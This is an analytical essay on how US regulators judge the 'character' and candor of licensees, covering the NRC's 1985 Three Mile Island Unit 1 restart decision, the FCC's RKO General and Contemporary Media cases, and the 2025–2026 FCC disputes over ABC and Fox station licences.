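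- Managers at the contractor Bechtel had harassed Richard Parks, an engineer who reported that the clean-up of Unit 2 was breaking safety procedures. GPU Nuclear knew of the harassment.
- GPU Nuclear had been late in giving the NRC three reports by outside consultants and lawyers, including one on Hartman's allegations.

The staff thought these failures less serious than Metropolitan Edison's and gave more weight to the improvements. In its regular assessment for the year to September 1982, the NRC put GPU Nuclear in the top category in seven of ten areas. The staff considered it most important that investigators had not implicated the company's current leaders in the old wrongdoing. They concluded that GPU Nuclear could and would run Unit 1 safely, on condition that certain former managers return to responsible posts only with the NRC's approval.

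The admission and the conclusion together imply that, under a purely forward-looking test, a company can gain by hiding misconduct until it has had time to reform. If the facts had come out in 1981, GPU would probably have lost the staff's support, but they came out after the company had reorganised, and it kept that support. The NRC was partly at fault, since it had known of Hartman's allegations from the start and had put its own investigation aside.

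### The restart decision

In February 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reversed its appeal board, which had ordered new hearings on the leak tests. The commissioners reasoned that their falsification mattered to Unit 1 only if the people behind it still worked there in important jobs. If they did, GPU Nuclear would be "a change only in name".

They reviewed everyone who had held a licence at Unit 2, and the managers above them up to the vice-president for generation. Two of them still had responsible jobs at Unit 1. Michael Ross, its manager of operations, had also held a Unit 2 licence, but NRC investigators found that he had spent only the minimum time there needed to keep it and had taken no part in the falsification. Brian Mehler, a former shift supervisor, might have known about the falsification. He now managed radioactive waste and did not operate the reactor.

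The commissioners were more lenient with the company's top executives. Dieckamp was still president of GPU and a director of GPU Nuclear, and William Kuhns was still GPU's chairman. Opponents of the restart argued that both men should answer for what their subordinates had done, or at least for not knowing about something so widespread. The commissioners replied that an executive is responsible for an employee's act only if he knew of it or was involved. They did fault both men for having no procedure to alert them to the problem, but thought the new organisation had corrected this.

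On May 29, 1985, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's members voted four to one to let Unit 1 restart. They acknowledged that Metropolitan Edison's management had failed badly, but wrote that "the company responsible no longer operates TMI-1". Their order gives figures for the change. Of GPU Nuclear's twelve senior employees, eight had joined the group after the accident, and three of the other four had never been involved with Metropolitan Edison. Of 435 key staff, 235 had joined since the accident and another 100 had come from elsewhere in GPU. The training department had grown from seven people to 55.

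The restart came with several conditions, some of which the commissioners had already imposed in February:

- Nobody who had operated or supervised Unit 2 before the accident could hold an operating or responsible management job at Unit 1 without the commissioners' approval. The bar also covered the old vice-president for generation and several other managers. Ross was exempt, and Mehler could stay in his current post.
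- GPU Nuclear had to keep three outside directors, who formed a safety committee with its own staff. Under GPU's plan, the committee would report to the NRC and the public.
- The company had to raise the reactor's power in stages, on a schedule approved by the NRC staff.
- The NRC would watch the start-up more closely than usual, and would carry out special inspections after six and twelve months.

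Only the first two conditions dealt with integrity. The commissioners said they imposed the others because the plant had been idle for six years. The staff had once proposed limiting the reactor to 25 per cent of full power and posting inspectors there around the clock, partly because of doubts about the operators' integrity. The commissioners rejected both measures as unnecessary.

The company had a legal advantage because it already held a licence. An applicant has to prove that it is fit to hold one, but Unit 1 had been licensed since 1974 and the NRC had only suspended the licence. The commissioners believed that the law obliged them to end the suspension once they had resolved the concerns behind it, even though one question about integrity was still open. Six weeks after the accident, Dieckamp had told a congressman by telegram that there was no evidence that anyone had recognised a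 pressure surge on the first day as a sign of core damage, or had withheld information. A board was still considering whether this was true. The commissioners said they would not shut the plant even after a finding of wrongdoing, because Dieckamp no longer had any part in its daily operation.

James Asselstine, the one commissioner who voted against, thought his colleagues had been satisfied with "shuffling around individuals". In his view, they had taken each scandal separately, moved the people most directly involved and declared the matter closed, without asking why this company kept having scandals. He pointed to failures under the new management, including the treatment of Parks and further procedural violations in the clean-up. The staff had also told the commissioners that GPU Nuclear was the most difficult licensee to deal with when it came to proving that safety equipment would survive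 an accident. Asselstine thought the company might still prove its fitness, and he wanted more hearings to give it the chance.

The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, answered that the NRC had dealt with the flaws one at a time because they had emerged that way, and that the changes in management were substantial. Commissioner Frederick Bernthal voted for the restart but thought the NRC should have held the extra hearings to earn public confidence. In a non-binding 1982 referendum, most voters in three nearby counties had opposed the restart.

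Opponents challenged the order in court, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld it in August 1985. In early October the Supreme Court declined to extend the shutdown, and the reactor restarted the next day. Courts reviewing such orders ask whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably, so the appeals court's ruling is weak evidence that GPU Nuclear deserved the NRC's trust.

### Whether new managers make a new character

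The commissioners' view is supported by the fact that a company has no will apart from the people who run it. If the managers who signed a false certificate have left and people with good records have replaced them, the old certificate is little guide to whether the next one will be true. The timing of GPU's changes is less reassuring. GPU offered its main plan for separating Unit 2's former staff from Unit 1 in June 1983, two months after the NRC staff reopened the question of integrity. Robert Arnold, the president of GPU Nuclear, stepped down in November, the month of the indictment. Asselstine thought that the company had acted only when a scandal threatened to delay the restart. A sincere company might have acted at the same times, since that was when the evidence came out, but, as at South Texas, reform under threat is weak evidence that a company's character has changed.

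Replacing managers also leaves the company's incentives unchanged. Unit 2's operators falsified leak tests because a failed test could force a shutdown, which is expensive. GPU Nuclear told the commissioners that each month without Unit 1 cost its customers $6.7 million and reduced shareholders' earnings by about $5 million. The new managers would face similar pressure from the same owner whenever a test went badly.

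The leak tests at Unit 1 support this objection. The same company ran both units under the same leakage limit. The staff found widespread falsification at Unit 2, where honest tests were hard to pass, and no clear case of it at Unit 1, where they were easy to pass. Differences between the two crews may explain some of this, but the stronger temptation to cheat at Unit 2 probably explains more. If so, a regulator should worry less about who the new managers are and more about what happens when they have bad news to report.

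Some of the changes did deal with this. A separate nuclear company did not have to compete with the rest of a utility for engineers. GPU Nuclear's executives could take safety and budget problems to the parent's board without going through Dieckamp, and the outside directors had their own staff to tell them when employees ignored procedures. The NRC could not observe a manager's sincerity, but it could check that these arrangements existed, as it could with the Seabrook owners' decommissioning fund. The weak point was that GPU chose the outside directors. Asselstine wanted the NRC to appoint another, from outside the nuclear industry.

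The staff found that Dieckamp, the parent company's president, "had not met his responsibilities" in 1981 and before, but accepted him because he had done nothing improper himself and GPU Nuclear was performing well. Keeping him away from daily operations may have protected the integrity of the next leak test, but it did less to change the parent company, where he could still influence safety spending and the treatment of managers who brought bad news.

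Bernthal pointed out that GPU also owned the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, under the same management, and that no commissioner had seriously tried to close it. He thought the doubts about GPU's integrity probably rested more on suspicion than on fact. Another explanation for the different treatment of the two reactors is that the NRC examined character closely only where an accident had forced it to. Either way, the NRC applied its standard inconsistently, because a management too dishonest to run one reactor should not have been running another.

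GPU Nuclear ran Unit 1 without a serious accident until it sold the plant in 1999. That record favours the majority's prediction over Asselstine's only slightly, because the NRC watched Unit 1 unusually closely at first, and no other American power reactor had an accident like Unit 2's in those years, whatever the character of its operator.

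## RKO General: losing a broadcast licence for lack of candor

GPU was allowed to run its reactor again after it replaced managers and moved its plants into a new subsidiary. The FCC has at times been much less forgiving. In 1980 it refused to renew RKO General's licence for a Boston television station, and a court upheld the refusal only because RKO had not disclosed an investigation of its parent company. The legal basis was the 1946 WOKO case, which concerned hidden shareholdings in a radio station in Albany, New York.

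### Why concealment can count for more than the fault

The hidden shareholder in WOKO was Sam Pickard, a vice-president of CBS. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. WOKO, Inc* (1946), he got the shares by promising to help the station join the CBS network and to supply free engineers, some newspaper publicity and a grand piano. He did not want his CBS colleagues to find out. Pickard, a former member of the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, assured the station's manager that the commission cared only whether any shareholder was foreign, according to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted by the broadcasters' trade association NAB (1946). The manager hid Pickard's shares for about twelve years in written applications and testimony.

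The Supreme Court upheld the refusal partly because it reasoned that WOKO should not be better off for supplying false names than for openly declining to name its shareholders. The FCC could have rejected the application if WOKO had openly declined.

Once the FCC knows that a network executive owns 24 per cent of a station, it can decide whether that is acceptable. But when a manager has testified falsely for twelve years, the FCC has no similar way to estimate what else the manager may have hidden.

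The Court did not require the FCC to refuse the licence. Justice Jackson wrote that the FCC might have been justified in deciding that WOKO's record of public service outweighed the deception. The appeals court had complained, in the opinion NAB reprinted, that the FCC ignored the value of the property its decision would make almost worthless. Brown noted that the FCC also turned down a reorganisation that would have saved the innocent shareholders' investment. The FCC was sometimes more lenient in later cases, and renewed one licence after the owners blamed a false ownership report on their lawyer and stopped using him. Brown also found that it rarely acted on the "useless" deceptions that the Court had said could count against a licensee.

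### General Tire's misconduct and RKO's silence

The General Tire & Rubber Company of Akron, Ohio, owned all of RKO. One O'Neil brother chaired both companies and ran RKO, and another ran General Tire. The main account of the case is Judge Mikva's opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington in *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981).

The dispute began in 1965, when RKO applied to renew its licence for KHJ-TV in Los Angeles and a rival applied for the same channel. The rival accused RKO of reciprocal trading. General Tire often bought from suppliers on the expectation that they would buy advertising on RKO's stations. Other rivals then challenged RKO's Boston station, WNAC-TV. The FCC provisionally renewed the Los Angeles licence in 1973, but made the final result depend on the Boston case. It later made the renewal of WOR-TV in New York depend on that case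 too. In 1974 a hearing judge decided the Boston case in RKO's favour, although he found that RKO had traded reciprocally.

Before the commissioners reviewed his decision, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, began to investigate General Tire. In December 1975 Community Broadcasting, one of the Boston rivals, asked the FCC to reopen the case. It filed 640 pages of exhibits and alleged that General Tire had bribed foreign officials, kept secret accounts abroad and defrauded the shareholders of companies it partly owned. RKO asked for extra time to consult people who might know the facts. In January 1976 it replied that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation".

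General Tire eventually admitted all of them. It settled with the SEC in May 1976 and agreed to have a committee of outside directors investigate the company. The committee's July 1977 report also described secret cash funds for political contributions in the United States and poor record-keeping at RKO's stations.

The FCC's candor finding was mostly about the months between RKO's denial and the settlement. In February 1976 the SEC opened a formal investigation, and General Tire told its shareholders about the preliminary findings. RKO did not tell the FCC about either until May and never corrected its January reply. FCC rules required applicants to report, within thirty days, any substantial change that might affect a pending decision.

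The FCC did not act on Community's request until June 1979. A year later it voted four to three to deny renewal of all three licences. The Christian Science Monitor's *US steps up effort to strip RKO General of TV stations* reported that the decision could also endanger RKO's 13 other stations, and valued RKO's broadcast holdings at more than $400 million.

### The grounds the court rejected

The FCC had given three reasons that it considered sufficient on their own: reciprocal trading, false financial reports and lack of candor. It treated General Tire's misconduct outside broadcasting as further weight against RKO. In December 1981 the appeals court accepted only the finding on candor as a basis for refusal.

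RKO's reciprocal deals dated from the early 1960s. Courts had long condemned companies that used market power to force such deals on suppliers, but they began to question voluntary ones only later in the decade. The FCC had held in the Los Angeles case that much the same conduct did not count against RKO. Mikva accepted that the FCC could adopt a stricter rule for the future, but rejected applying it to conduct that had ended almost fifteen years earlier. He also doubted that the FCC could predict RKO's behaviour in the 1980s from the company's conduct between 1961 and 1964.

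RKO's financial reports gave inaccurate figures for barter, the exchange of advertising time for goods and services. Its controller had been complaining about the barter records since 1972, and the FCC inferred that he must have known the figures were inaccurate when he certified them. RKO denied this in sworn statements. The FCC called the statements "not credible" without hearing the witnesses, and the court held that the FCC could not judge intent that way. RKO also had little obvious motive to misreport barter, which reportedly made up less than 5 per cent of station revenue and had no effect on profits. The FCC had admitted that its reporting form was badly designed.

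General Tire's bribes and secret funds were the most serious wrongdoing in the case, but they had little effect on the outcome. The FCC had said they were not disqualifying by themselves, and the record did not show that any RKO officer had taken part or known of them before the investigations. Mikva thought they still reflected badly on a wholly owned subsidiary, and he was puzzled that the FCC judged corporate owners more leniently than individual ones. The FCC reasoned that a company can replace its managers, and the NRC staff later made the same assumption at Three Mile Island.

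### Why candor was enough in Boston

RKO argued that its January reply was technically correct because it said only that Community had not proved its charges. The FCC conceded that this might be so, but the court thought it irrelevant because the complaint was about what RKO had left out. An applicant for a licence must volunteer the facts that the regulator needs, whereas a defendant in an ordinary lawsuit can make the other side prove its case.

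The other defences failed for similar reasons. RKO said that it had followed its lawyers' advice, but the court did not believe that lawyers had run the companies' strategy through so many filings without the executives. RKO also pointed out that Community had itself sent the FCC General Tire's annual SEC filing. Mikva called this "specious to a fault", since a rival's disclosure is no evidence of RKO's willingness to disclose. RKO's argument that nobody had shown the FCC to be misled failed under WOKO.

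The court did not require proof that RKO's officers knew about the bribes in early 1976. Either RKO was protecting its parent, or the parent was protecting itself by withholding information from RKO. In both cases, the FCC could expect not to be told news that would hurt the group. At Three Mile Island, the NRC cleared the top executives because it found no evidence that they had known of the falsified tests. Under the reasoning in RKO, their ignorance would not have excused the company.

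The candor finding was open to challenge because the FCC had not held a hearing on it, and the court had overturned the finding on the financial reports for that reason. Mikva answered that a hearing on candor would have had nothing to establish. The FCC could compare what RKO had told it in 1976 with what General Tire had since admitted, much as a judge can punish contempt committed in the courtroom. To keep agencies from routinely skipping hearings, the court set three conditions: the misconduct must take place before the agency itself and be too blatant to deny, the company must actually know the accusation, and it must have a chance to defend itself.

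### Los Angeles, New York and the sale

For the same reasons, the court did not uphold the other two refusals. RKO had concealed the facts in the Boston proceeding, and the FCC had held no separate inquiry into what that meant for the other stations. The Los Angeles renewal had depended only on reciprocal trading, a ground the court had rejected. The FCC had also judged the Boston station's news and local programmes mediocre to poor, but had made no new findings about the other stations. The court sent both cases back to the FCC. RKO could no longer dispute that it had lacked candor in Boston, but the FCC could decide how much weight to give this, and could even conclude that such a company should not hold a licence anywhere.

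In September 1980 the FCC ordered hearings on RKO's 13 other stations on the theory that character "is not divisible", which would mean that a company too dishonest to hold a licence in Boston was also unfit to hold one in Los Angeles. James Quello, an FCC commissioner, called the theory preposterous in *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (1980), because it turned one finding into a series of refusals. As a matter of evidence the FCC had the better argument, since RKO's candor depended on its head office and parent company, not on the staff of a single station. Quello's objection is stronger against the size of the penalty, which could have grown from one licence to sixteen.

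The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1982. RKO lost the Boston licence and sold the station's physical assets for $24 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RKO Appeals Revocation of Its Broadcast Licenses* (1987). The remaining cases went to Edward Kuhlmann, an FCC hearing judge. In 1986 he rejected a plan to sell the Los Angeles station because he had not yet decided whether RKO was fit to hold its other licences, the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rejects RKO Deal to Sell KHJ-TV* reported.

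In August 1987 Kuhlmann ruled that RKO should lose its Los Angeles television licence and 13 others, and described its dishonesty as unprecedented. By then the case also included charges that RKO's radio networks had overbilled advertisers and that the company had destroyed an audit report. RKO appealed to the commissioners that October, saying that it had itself discovered the overbilling and reported it to the FCC, and that the audit report still existed.

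The FCC ended the cases in July 1988 by approving a settlement. Quello (1988), in *Statement on Settlement Agreement of RKO Broadcast Properties*, thought this reasonable "given the complexity and the longevity of the proceedings", which had started 23 years earlier. RKO had already lined up Disney as a buyer for its Los Angeles station and hoped to get $217 million. Disney did acquire the station, which was called KCAL-TV by the time Sports Business Daily (1996) reported that Disney had agreed to sell it.

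### The narrow policy of 1986 and the wider one of 1990

While the RKO cases dragged on, the FCC tried to define what it meant by character. Judge Garland recounted in *Contemporary Media, Inc., et al. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000) that the agency had previously considered almost anything when judging character, with inconsistent results. The new policy is usually dated 1986, but the FCC adopted it in December 1985 and published it the next month, according to FindLaw's *Character evaluation of broadcast applicants*.

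Under this policy the FCC would look at breaches of the Communications Act and of its own rules and policies, including the duty to be truthful. It would consider misconduct elsewhere only if a court or another agency had ruled on it, and only if it fell into one of three groups:

- fraudulent statements to another government agency;
- crimes involving false statements or dishonesty;
- breaches of antitrust or other competition law connected with broadcasting.

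General Tire's foreign bribes would probably not have counted against RKO, because General Tire had settled with the SEC and no court had ruled on them. RKO's silence about the bribes would still have counted. The FCC also kept an exception under which it might consider misconduct outside broadcasting even before a court had ruled, if the misconduct would "shock the conscience".

In May 1990 the FCC decided that its list was too narrow. *FCC Modifies Rule on Criminals, Licenses* (1990), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, described the change as the reversal of a Reagan-era rule. Any felony conviction would now be relevant, on the theory that people who break serious laws are more likely to break the FCC's rules. A conviction would not disqualify an applicant automatically. The FCC declined to rank felonies and said it would consider how wilful, frequent, recent and serious the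 misconduct was, whether managers or owners took part, any efforts to correct it, the applicant's record of following FCC rules, and whether the applicant had reformed.

The FCC still applies broadly the same test. Broadcast Law Blog, written by a communications lawyer, describes how the FCC applied it to an Alabama station owner convicted of ethics felonies he committed as a state legislator.

### A crime with no connection to broadcasting

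*Contemporary Media* tested the 1990 policy in an extreme case. Michael Rice was the sole owner and president of three companies with five radio stations in Missouri and Indiana. In 1994 a court convicted him of twelve felonies for sexually abusing five children between 1985 and 1990. The FCC revoked the companies' licences, and the companies argued that the crimes had no connection to running a radio station, the kind of link the South Texas board had required.

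The appeals court upheld the revocation in June 2000. Garland reasoned that broadcasting regulation is largely self-policing, so the FCC may consider any felony when predicting whether a licensee will obey its rules. He thought it rational to infer that a man who would commit such crimes would be just as unwilling to obey rules requiring honesty with the FCC.

Rice's crimes are poor evidence about whether his companies would file accurate reports, even if most people would not want him to hold a public licence of any kind. The FCC had shown little confidence in that link in earlier decisions. In 1984 it found no reason to count a second-degree murder conviction against an applicant's majority shareholder, who had committed the crime long before and whom the state had declared rehabilitated. In 1996 it renewed the licences of a company whose owner faced child-pornography charges, because a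 state court had put him on probation without entering a conviction. The 1996 decision follows the rule about adjudicated wrongs, but whether a court enters a conviction has little to do with whether a licensee tells the truth.

Garland added that Rice's companies had in fact deceived the FCC, which confirmed the inference in his case. After his arrest they reported that he had "absolutely no managerial, policy, or consultative role" in their affairs. This was true at the time, when he was in hospital. But after his discharge in October 1991 he became involved in programming and personnel decisions, tried to have employees fired and discussed selling stations. In May 1992 one of the companies told the FCC that there had been "no change" in his status.

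The companies may have made the false report more because of their situation than because of a general disposition to break the law. The prosecution gave them a strong reason to hide Rice's role, just as the SEC investigation gave RKO a reason to stay quiet. A crime unrelated to broadcasting can therefore be useful to a regulator mainly because it shows how the licensee behaves when it has something damaging to report. The court did not have to rely on the crimes alone, because the companies' lawyers conceded at the hearing that intentional misrepresentation would be enough to justify revocation.

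### How the FCC proves intent

The FCC treats a false statement as misrepresentation and an evasive or incomplete one as lack of candor. Both now require an intent to deceive. The two can be hard to distinguish, and the FCC often finds both in the same testimony.

People seldom admit they meant to deceive, so the FCC infers intent. It can do so from evidence that the speaker knew the statement was false. Rice's companies said they had signalled his new role by dropping the word "consultative" from their second report. Garland replied that only a line-by-line comparison of the two reports would have revealed the change, and that managers taking Rice's instructions must have known he was not excluded.

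The other way is to look for a motive. The FCC's *In re Applications of Herbert L. Schoenbohm* (1998) concerned an amateur radio operator in the Virgin Islands who had been convicted of using illicit codes to make free long-distance calls. He first told the FCC that he had made unauthorised calls. Two months later he wrote that his conviction was "solely" for having certain codes in his mind. The FCC found no credible reason for the new version except a wish to make the crime look less serious, and it refused to renew his licences because of both the fraud and the testimony.

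The intent requirement makes the RKO decision harder to repeat. Mikva said that the FCC did not need to show that RKO's officers had wilfully intended to misrepresent anything, which was a large part of why it could act without a hearing. If lack of candor requires intent, the FCC has to decide what the officers knew and meant, and it had failed to investigate that question properly for the barter reports. The FCC might well have won anyway, because General Tire was resisting the SEC at the time and an open admission by RKO to the FCC would have undermined that resistance. But RKO would have been able to call its witnesses at a hearing.

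### Whether the penalty is too severe to use

Quello called the 1980 decision the harshest punishment in FCC history and said it went far beyond what deterrence required. Courts regard the loss of a licence as the FCC's decision about whom it can trust, not as punishment, and Garland rejected an argument by Rice's companies that revocation was an excessive fine. The distinction means little to an owner. RKO got $24 million for a profitable Boston station without its licence and hoped to get $217 million for a Los Angeles station that still had one. The two markets are different, but the licence probably accounts for most of the gap.

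With that much at stake, a company has every reason to fight for as long as it can. As Mikva pointed out, RKO kept running its stations and collecting the income throughout the litigation. The FCC has reasons to hesitate too. Its hearing judge and Broadcast Bureau had favoured RKO in the Boston case, three of the seven commissioners voted against the refusals, and after Kuhlmann's ruling the commissioners settled. The licensees that lost everything in these cases were much smaller: one Albany station, Rice's small group and an amateur operator. These few cases suggest that a large company can reasonably expect to negotiate, but they cannot show how often the FCC lets deception pass, or how many licensees have told the truth because they knew about WOKO and RKO.

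Quello favoured a milder remedy, in which General Tire would have handed its RKO shares directly to its 45,000 shareholders. That would have separated the stations from the parent's management and spared innocent investors. The FCC refused, and the court agreed, because owners have little reason to obey the rules if they can pass on or sell a station without loss when caught. The remedies the FCC can easily impose tend to cost the wrongdoer least. It uses fines for ordinary breaches, and Broadcast Law Blog notes that even in the most serious cases an owner can sometimes arrange a sale and avoid a total loss.

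Refusing a licence is more practical in broadcasting than in most industries. Several groups had applied for RKO's Boston channel and were ready to run it, so viewers stood to lose very little. The FCC has also made its hearings cheaper by deciding most of them on written evidence since November 2020, with live witnesses only where the judge thinks fairness requires them. That should shorten some cases, although disputes about intent are the most likely to need witnesses.

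## ABC and Fox: character review as political pressure

The FCC's cases against RKO and Rice's companies rested on false or missing statements to the agency. A vaguer test of character would have let the FCC act against these companies for other reasons, including dislike of their owners or programmes. That possibility is the most serious objection to judging licensees by character. The Supreme Court raised it in 1957, and it arose again in two disputes over television licences between 2023 and 2026.

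### Konigsberg's two cases

Raphael Konigsberg was a social worker and former army officer who entered law school at 39 and passed the California bar examination. In 1954 the state's bar examiners refused to certify him, saying he had not shown that he was of good moral character or that he did not advocate overthrowing the government. A former Communist had testified that Konigsberg attended party meetings in 1941, and Konigsberg had written editorials attacking the Korean War and American politicians. He also refused to answer questions about his political associations. Forty-two people vouched for his character, and no witness testified that it was bad.

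Justice Black, writing for the majority in *Konigsberg v. State Bar* (1957), warned that any definition of good moral character would reflect "the attitudes, experiences, and prejudices of the definer". But the Court left the character requirement in place, and Black accepted that it had served a useful purpose. The Court dealt with the vague standard by checking the evidence in the particular case, and ruled for Konigsberg because that evidence gave no rational ground for doubting his honesty or his respect for the law.

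Despite that remedy, California refused Konigsberg a licence again, this time because he would not answer the questions, and in 1961 the Court upheld the refusal. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Konigsberg v. State Bar*, the majority thought the questions were meant to keep dangerous people out of positions of trust, not to penalise opinions. Black dissented, and the Court limited the ruling in three bar-admission cases in 1971.

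The second case matters for any regulator that relies on candor. An official who is barred from refusing a licence because of the applicant's opinions can still ask about them and treat silence as a failure to cooperate. The argument for candor in nuclear power and broadcasting assumed that the regulator asked about things it needed to know, such as who owned a station or whether a pipe was leaking.

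### The order to ABC's stations

On April 28, 2026, the FCC told the Walt Disney Company to apply within 30 days to renew the licences of all eight television stations that its ABC subsidiary owns. The licences were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. In the three-paragraph *Order* (2026), the head of the FCC's video division wrote that the agency had been investigating the stations for possible violations, including unlawful discrimination, and that Disney had "purported to respond" to two sets of questions. He relied on a rule that lets the FCC call for an early application when it regards one as essential to an investigation. He added that the review would let the FCC check whether the stations were meeting their public interest obligations "more broadly".

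The discrimination inquiry concerned Disney's diversity programmes. The FCC suspected that the company had hired, promoted or paid people according to race or sex. A month after the order, the FCC (2026) published a notice inviting objections to the renewals and reminding broadcasters that they must maintain the character required to hold a licence. The notice cited section 308(b) of the Communications Act and the FCC's character policies of 1986 and 1990, but identified no conduct by ABC that showed bad character under them.

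Disney and ABC sued on August 18. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) is one side's account, but much of it consists of dated public statements by President Trump and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr. Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences since the network's moderators corrected him in a 2024 election debate. The complaint describes disputes over three kinds of programming:

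- In September 2025 the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel criticised how Trump and his supporters had reacted to the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said that companies could act on Kimmel or "there is going to be additional work for the FCC ahead". ABC suspended the show for several days. On April 23, 2026, Kimmel joked that the First Lady had the glow of "an expectant widow", and two days later there was a shooting at the dinner he had been parodying. Trump demanded on April 27 that ABC fire him. The FCC issued its order the next day.
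- In February 2026 the FCC began questioning whether the talk show *The View* had to give rival election candidates equal time. Its staff had ruled in 2002 that the show was exempt as a news interview programme. By July they were asking for the hosts' and producers' political donations and for internal messages about which candidates to invite.
- On July 16 ABC chose not to broadcast a speech by Trump live. Trump said during the speech that this should cost ABC and NBC their licences, and Carr later said that the FCC would consider the decision in its review.

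ABC also argued that the FCC could only refuse its applications or leave them pending for years, because the Communications Act, as the company reads it, bars the agency from renewing a licence more than thirty days before it expires. ABC had answered more than 600 requests and handed over about 13,000 pages. The New York station WABC-TV pointed out in its objection to the order that the investigators had never suggested that their ordinary powers were insufficient.

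The FCC gave a fuller explanation in court than it had in April. In *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), government lawyers wrote that after a year Disney's answers were still "deficient and nonresponsive", and that company-wide employment policies governed the stations. They said the FCC had made no decision and would renew the licences if the stations met the criteria. The stations could keep broadcasting in the meantime, even if the matter went to a hearing. The lawyers also argued that ABC was in the wrong court, because Congress required challenges to FCC orders to be filed in the courts of appeals.

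Some of this defence is reasonable. A broadcaster must obey discrimination law even if the president dislikes its comedians, and a regulator has to be able to act on incomplete answers. But until that week the FCC had not called for an early renewal in more than half a century, and it had never called for one from all the stations owned by a single network at once. If the aim was to learn about hiring, it is hard to see what a licence application would add to the documents that investigators could already demand. The threat of losing the licence might have made Disney answer more fully, but it would also have made ABC more careful about its programmes.

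On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington halted the review with a preliminary injunction, which holds until the case is decided. *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (Reason, 2026) reports that she called the possible loss of the licences an "existential" penalty, severe enough to make an ordinary broadcaster afraid to speak. A company that alleges retaliation has to show that its speech caused the government's action, and AliKhan found that ABC had done so "at this stage", according to *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026). She also refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order* (Lindsay, 2026).

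AliKhan wrote that it was "not a close case", but she did not give ABC everything it wanted. Kunzelman and Bedayn (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*, reported that she declined to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" meant to influence ABC's editorial choices, because the company had not said what those future threats might be. An FCC spokesperson called the injunction wrong on the facts and the law. AliKhan found only that ABC would probably win on retaliation, so the injunction does not settle whether Disney discriminated.

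### The petition against Fox's Philadelphia station

In July 2023 the Media and Democracy Project, a campaign group, asked the FCC not to renew the licence of WTXF, a Philadelphia station owned by Fox Corporation. The group argued that Fox lacked the character to hold a licence because its cable channel, Fox News, had knowingly broadcast false claims about the 2020 election. The petition drew on a defamation suit by the voting-machine company Dominion. The group's supporters included Preston Padden, once Rupert Murdoch's chief lobbyist in Washington. In a joint statement quoted by Michigan Public (2025), he and the group said they were relying on "judicial findings" of repeated false statements by Fox News.

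By the time the FCC responded, a conservative group, the Center for American Rights, had also filed three complaints about coverage of the 2024 election. In one, it accused ABC's Philadelphia station, WPVI, of favouring Kamala Harris in the debate and asked for a formal reprimand. The others concerned CBS and NBC stations in New York.

On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump took office, FCC staff dismissed all four at the direction of the departing chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel. She said the FCC should not be "the President's speech police" or "journalism's censor-in-chief", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In the Fox case, the staff also relied on the narrower ground that the petitioners had not proved a link between commentary on Fox News and the editorial operations of the Philadelphia station, according to The Desk's *FCC tosses petition that challenged licensed of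 Fox-owned WTXF* (2025).

Carr became chairman on January 20. Two days later the FCC revived the complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC, saying the staff had dismissed the ABC complaint too early and without enough investigation. It did not revive the petition against Fox. The Media and Democracy Project asked the full commission in February 2025 to review the dismissal of the Fox petition. In July 2026, still without a decision, it asked the federal appeals court in Washington to order the FCC to decide, according to The Desk's *Media group asks appeals court to force FCC action* (2026). In its July 14 announcement of the filing, the group accused Carr of playing "hide the ball" with the courts (Media and Democracy Project, 2026).

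### Whether the FCC treated like cases alike

Rosenworcel's FCC treated the four cases alike by rejecting them all. Carr's FCC could also have treated them alike, by reopening all or none, but it reopened only some. The Fox and ABC cases do differ, though, and the differences do not all favour the same side.

The Fox petition was better supported by evidence than the complaint against WPVI. It could cite a court's findings that statements were false, while the WPVI complaint concerned whether moderators had corrected one candidate more often than the other. But the FCC's 1986 policy limits which court rulings count, and a defamation case does not fit easily into any of its categories, so the petition could have failed even before a sympathetic commission.

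The ABC complaint had a clearer link to a licensed station. ABC's station had carried the debate itself, whereas Fox News is a cable channel that the FCC does not license. This difference could justify investigating WPVI and not WTXF. It is a less convincing explanation for the FCC's actions in 2026, when it demanded employment records from parts of Disney that, by ABC's account, had nothing to do with its stations. In the Fox case, FCC staff had required proof that conduct elsewhere in the company affected the station. Government lawyers claimed that Disney's company-wide policies provided such a link, but Fox's critics could make a similar argument about owners who control both a cable channel and a station. In 1980 the FCC itself had argued against RKO that a company's character "is not divisible".

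The FCC also revived the case with the lighter potential penalty and left the more serious one closed. The ABC complaint asked for a reprimand. The Fox petition formally challenged a licence renewal, the stage at which the Communications Act calls for a judgement about the licensee. The FCC then ordered an early renewal for ABC.

The two Philadelphia cases are too few and too different to prove bias by themselves, but Carr's statements add to the evidence. In March 2026, he replied to a Trump post about coverage of the Iran conflict by warning stations airing "fake news" to correct course before their renewals or lose their licences. ABC's complaint also quotes his comment on the April order: "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should." A regulator concerned only with employment records would have had little reason to say either. The most likely explanation is that the FCC's leaders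 used the agency's broad standards to pursue broadcasters the president disliked, although the court has not yet made a final finding on that.

### What protected the licensees, and what did not

Broadcasters already have more written criteria than most licensees. Under the Communications Act, a renewal review covers only the particular station and its last licence term, and the FCC considers whether the station has served the public interest, committed serious violations or shown a pattern of abuse. The criteria for violations and abuse are fairly precise, but the public interest can include almost anything, and the FCC relied on it in the April order. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that opposed the review, argued that the agency was creating a new version of the Fairness Doctrine, its abandoned rule that broadcasters must cover controversial issues in a balanced way. A precise list gives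 little protection if the regulator can add a general ground to it. The FCC also cited its character policies without saying what ABC had done that fell under them, which is a similar fault.

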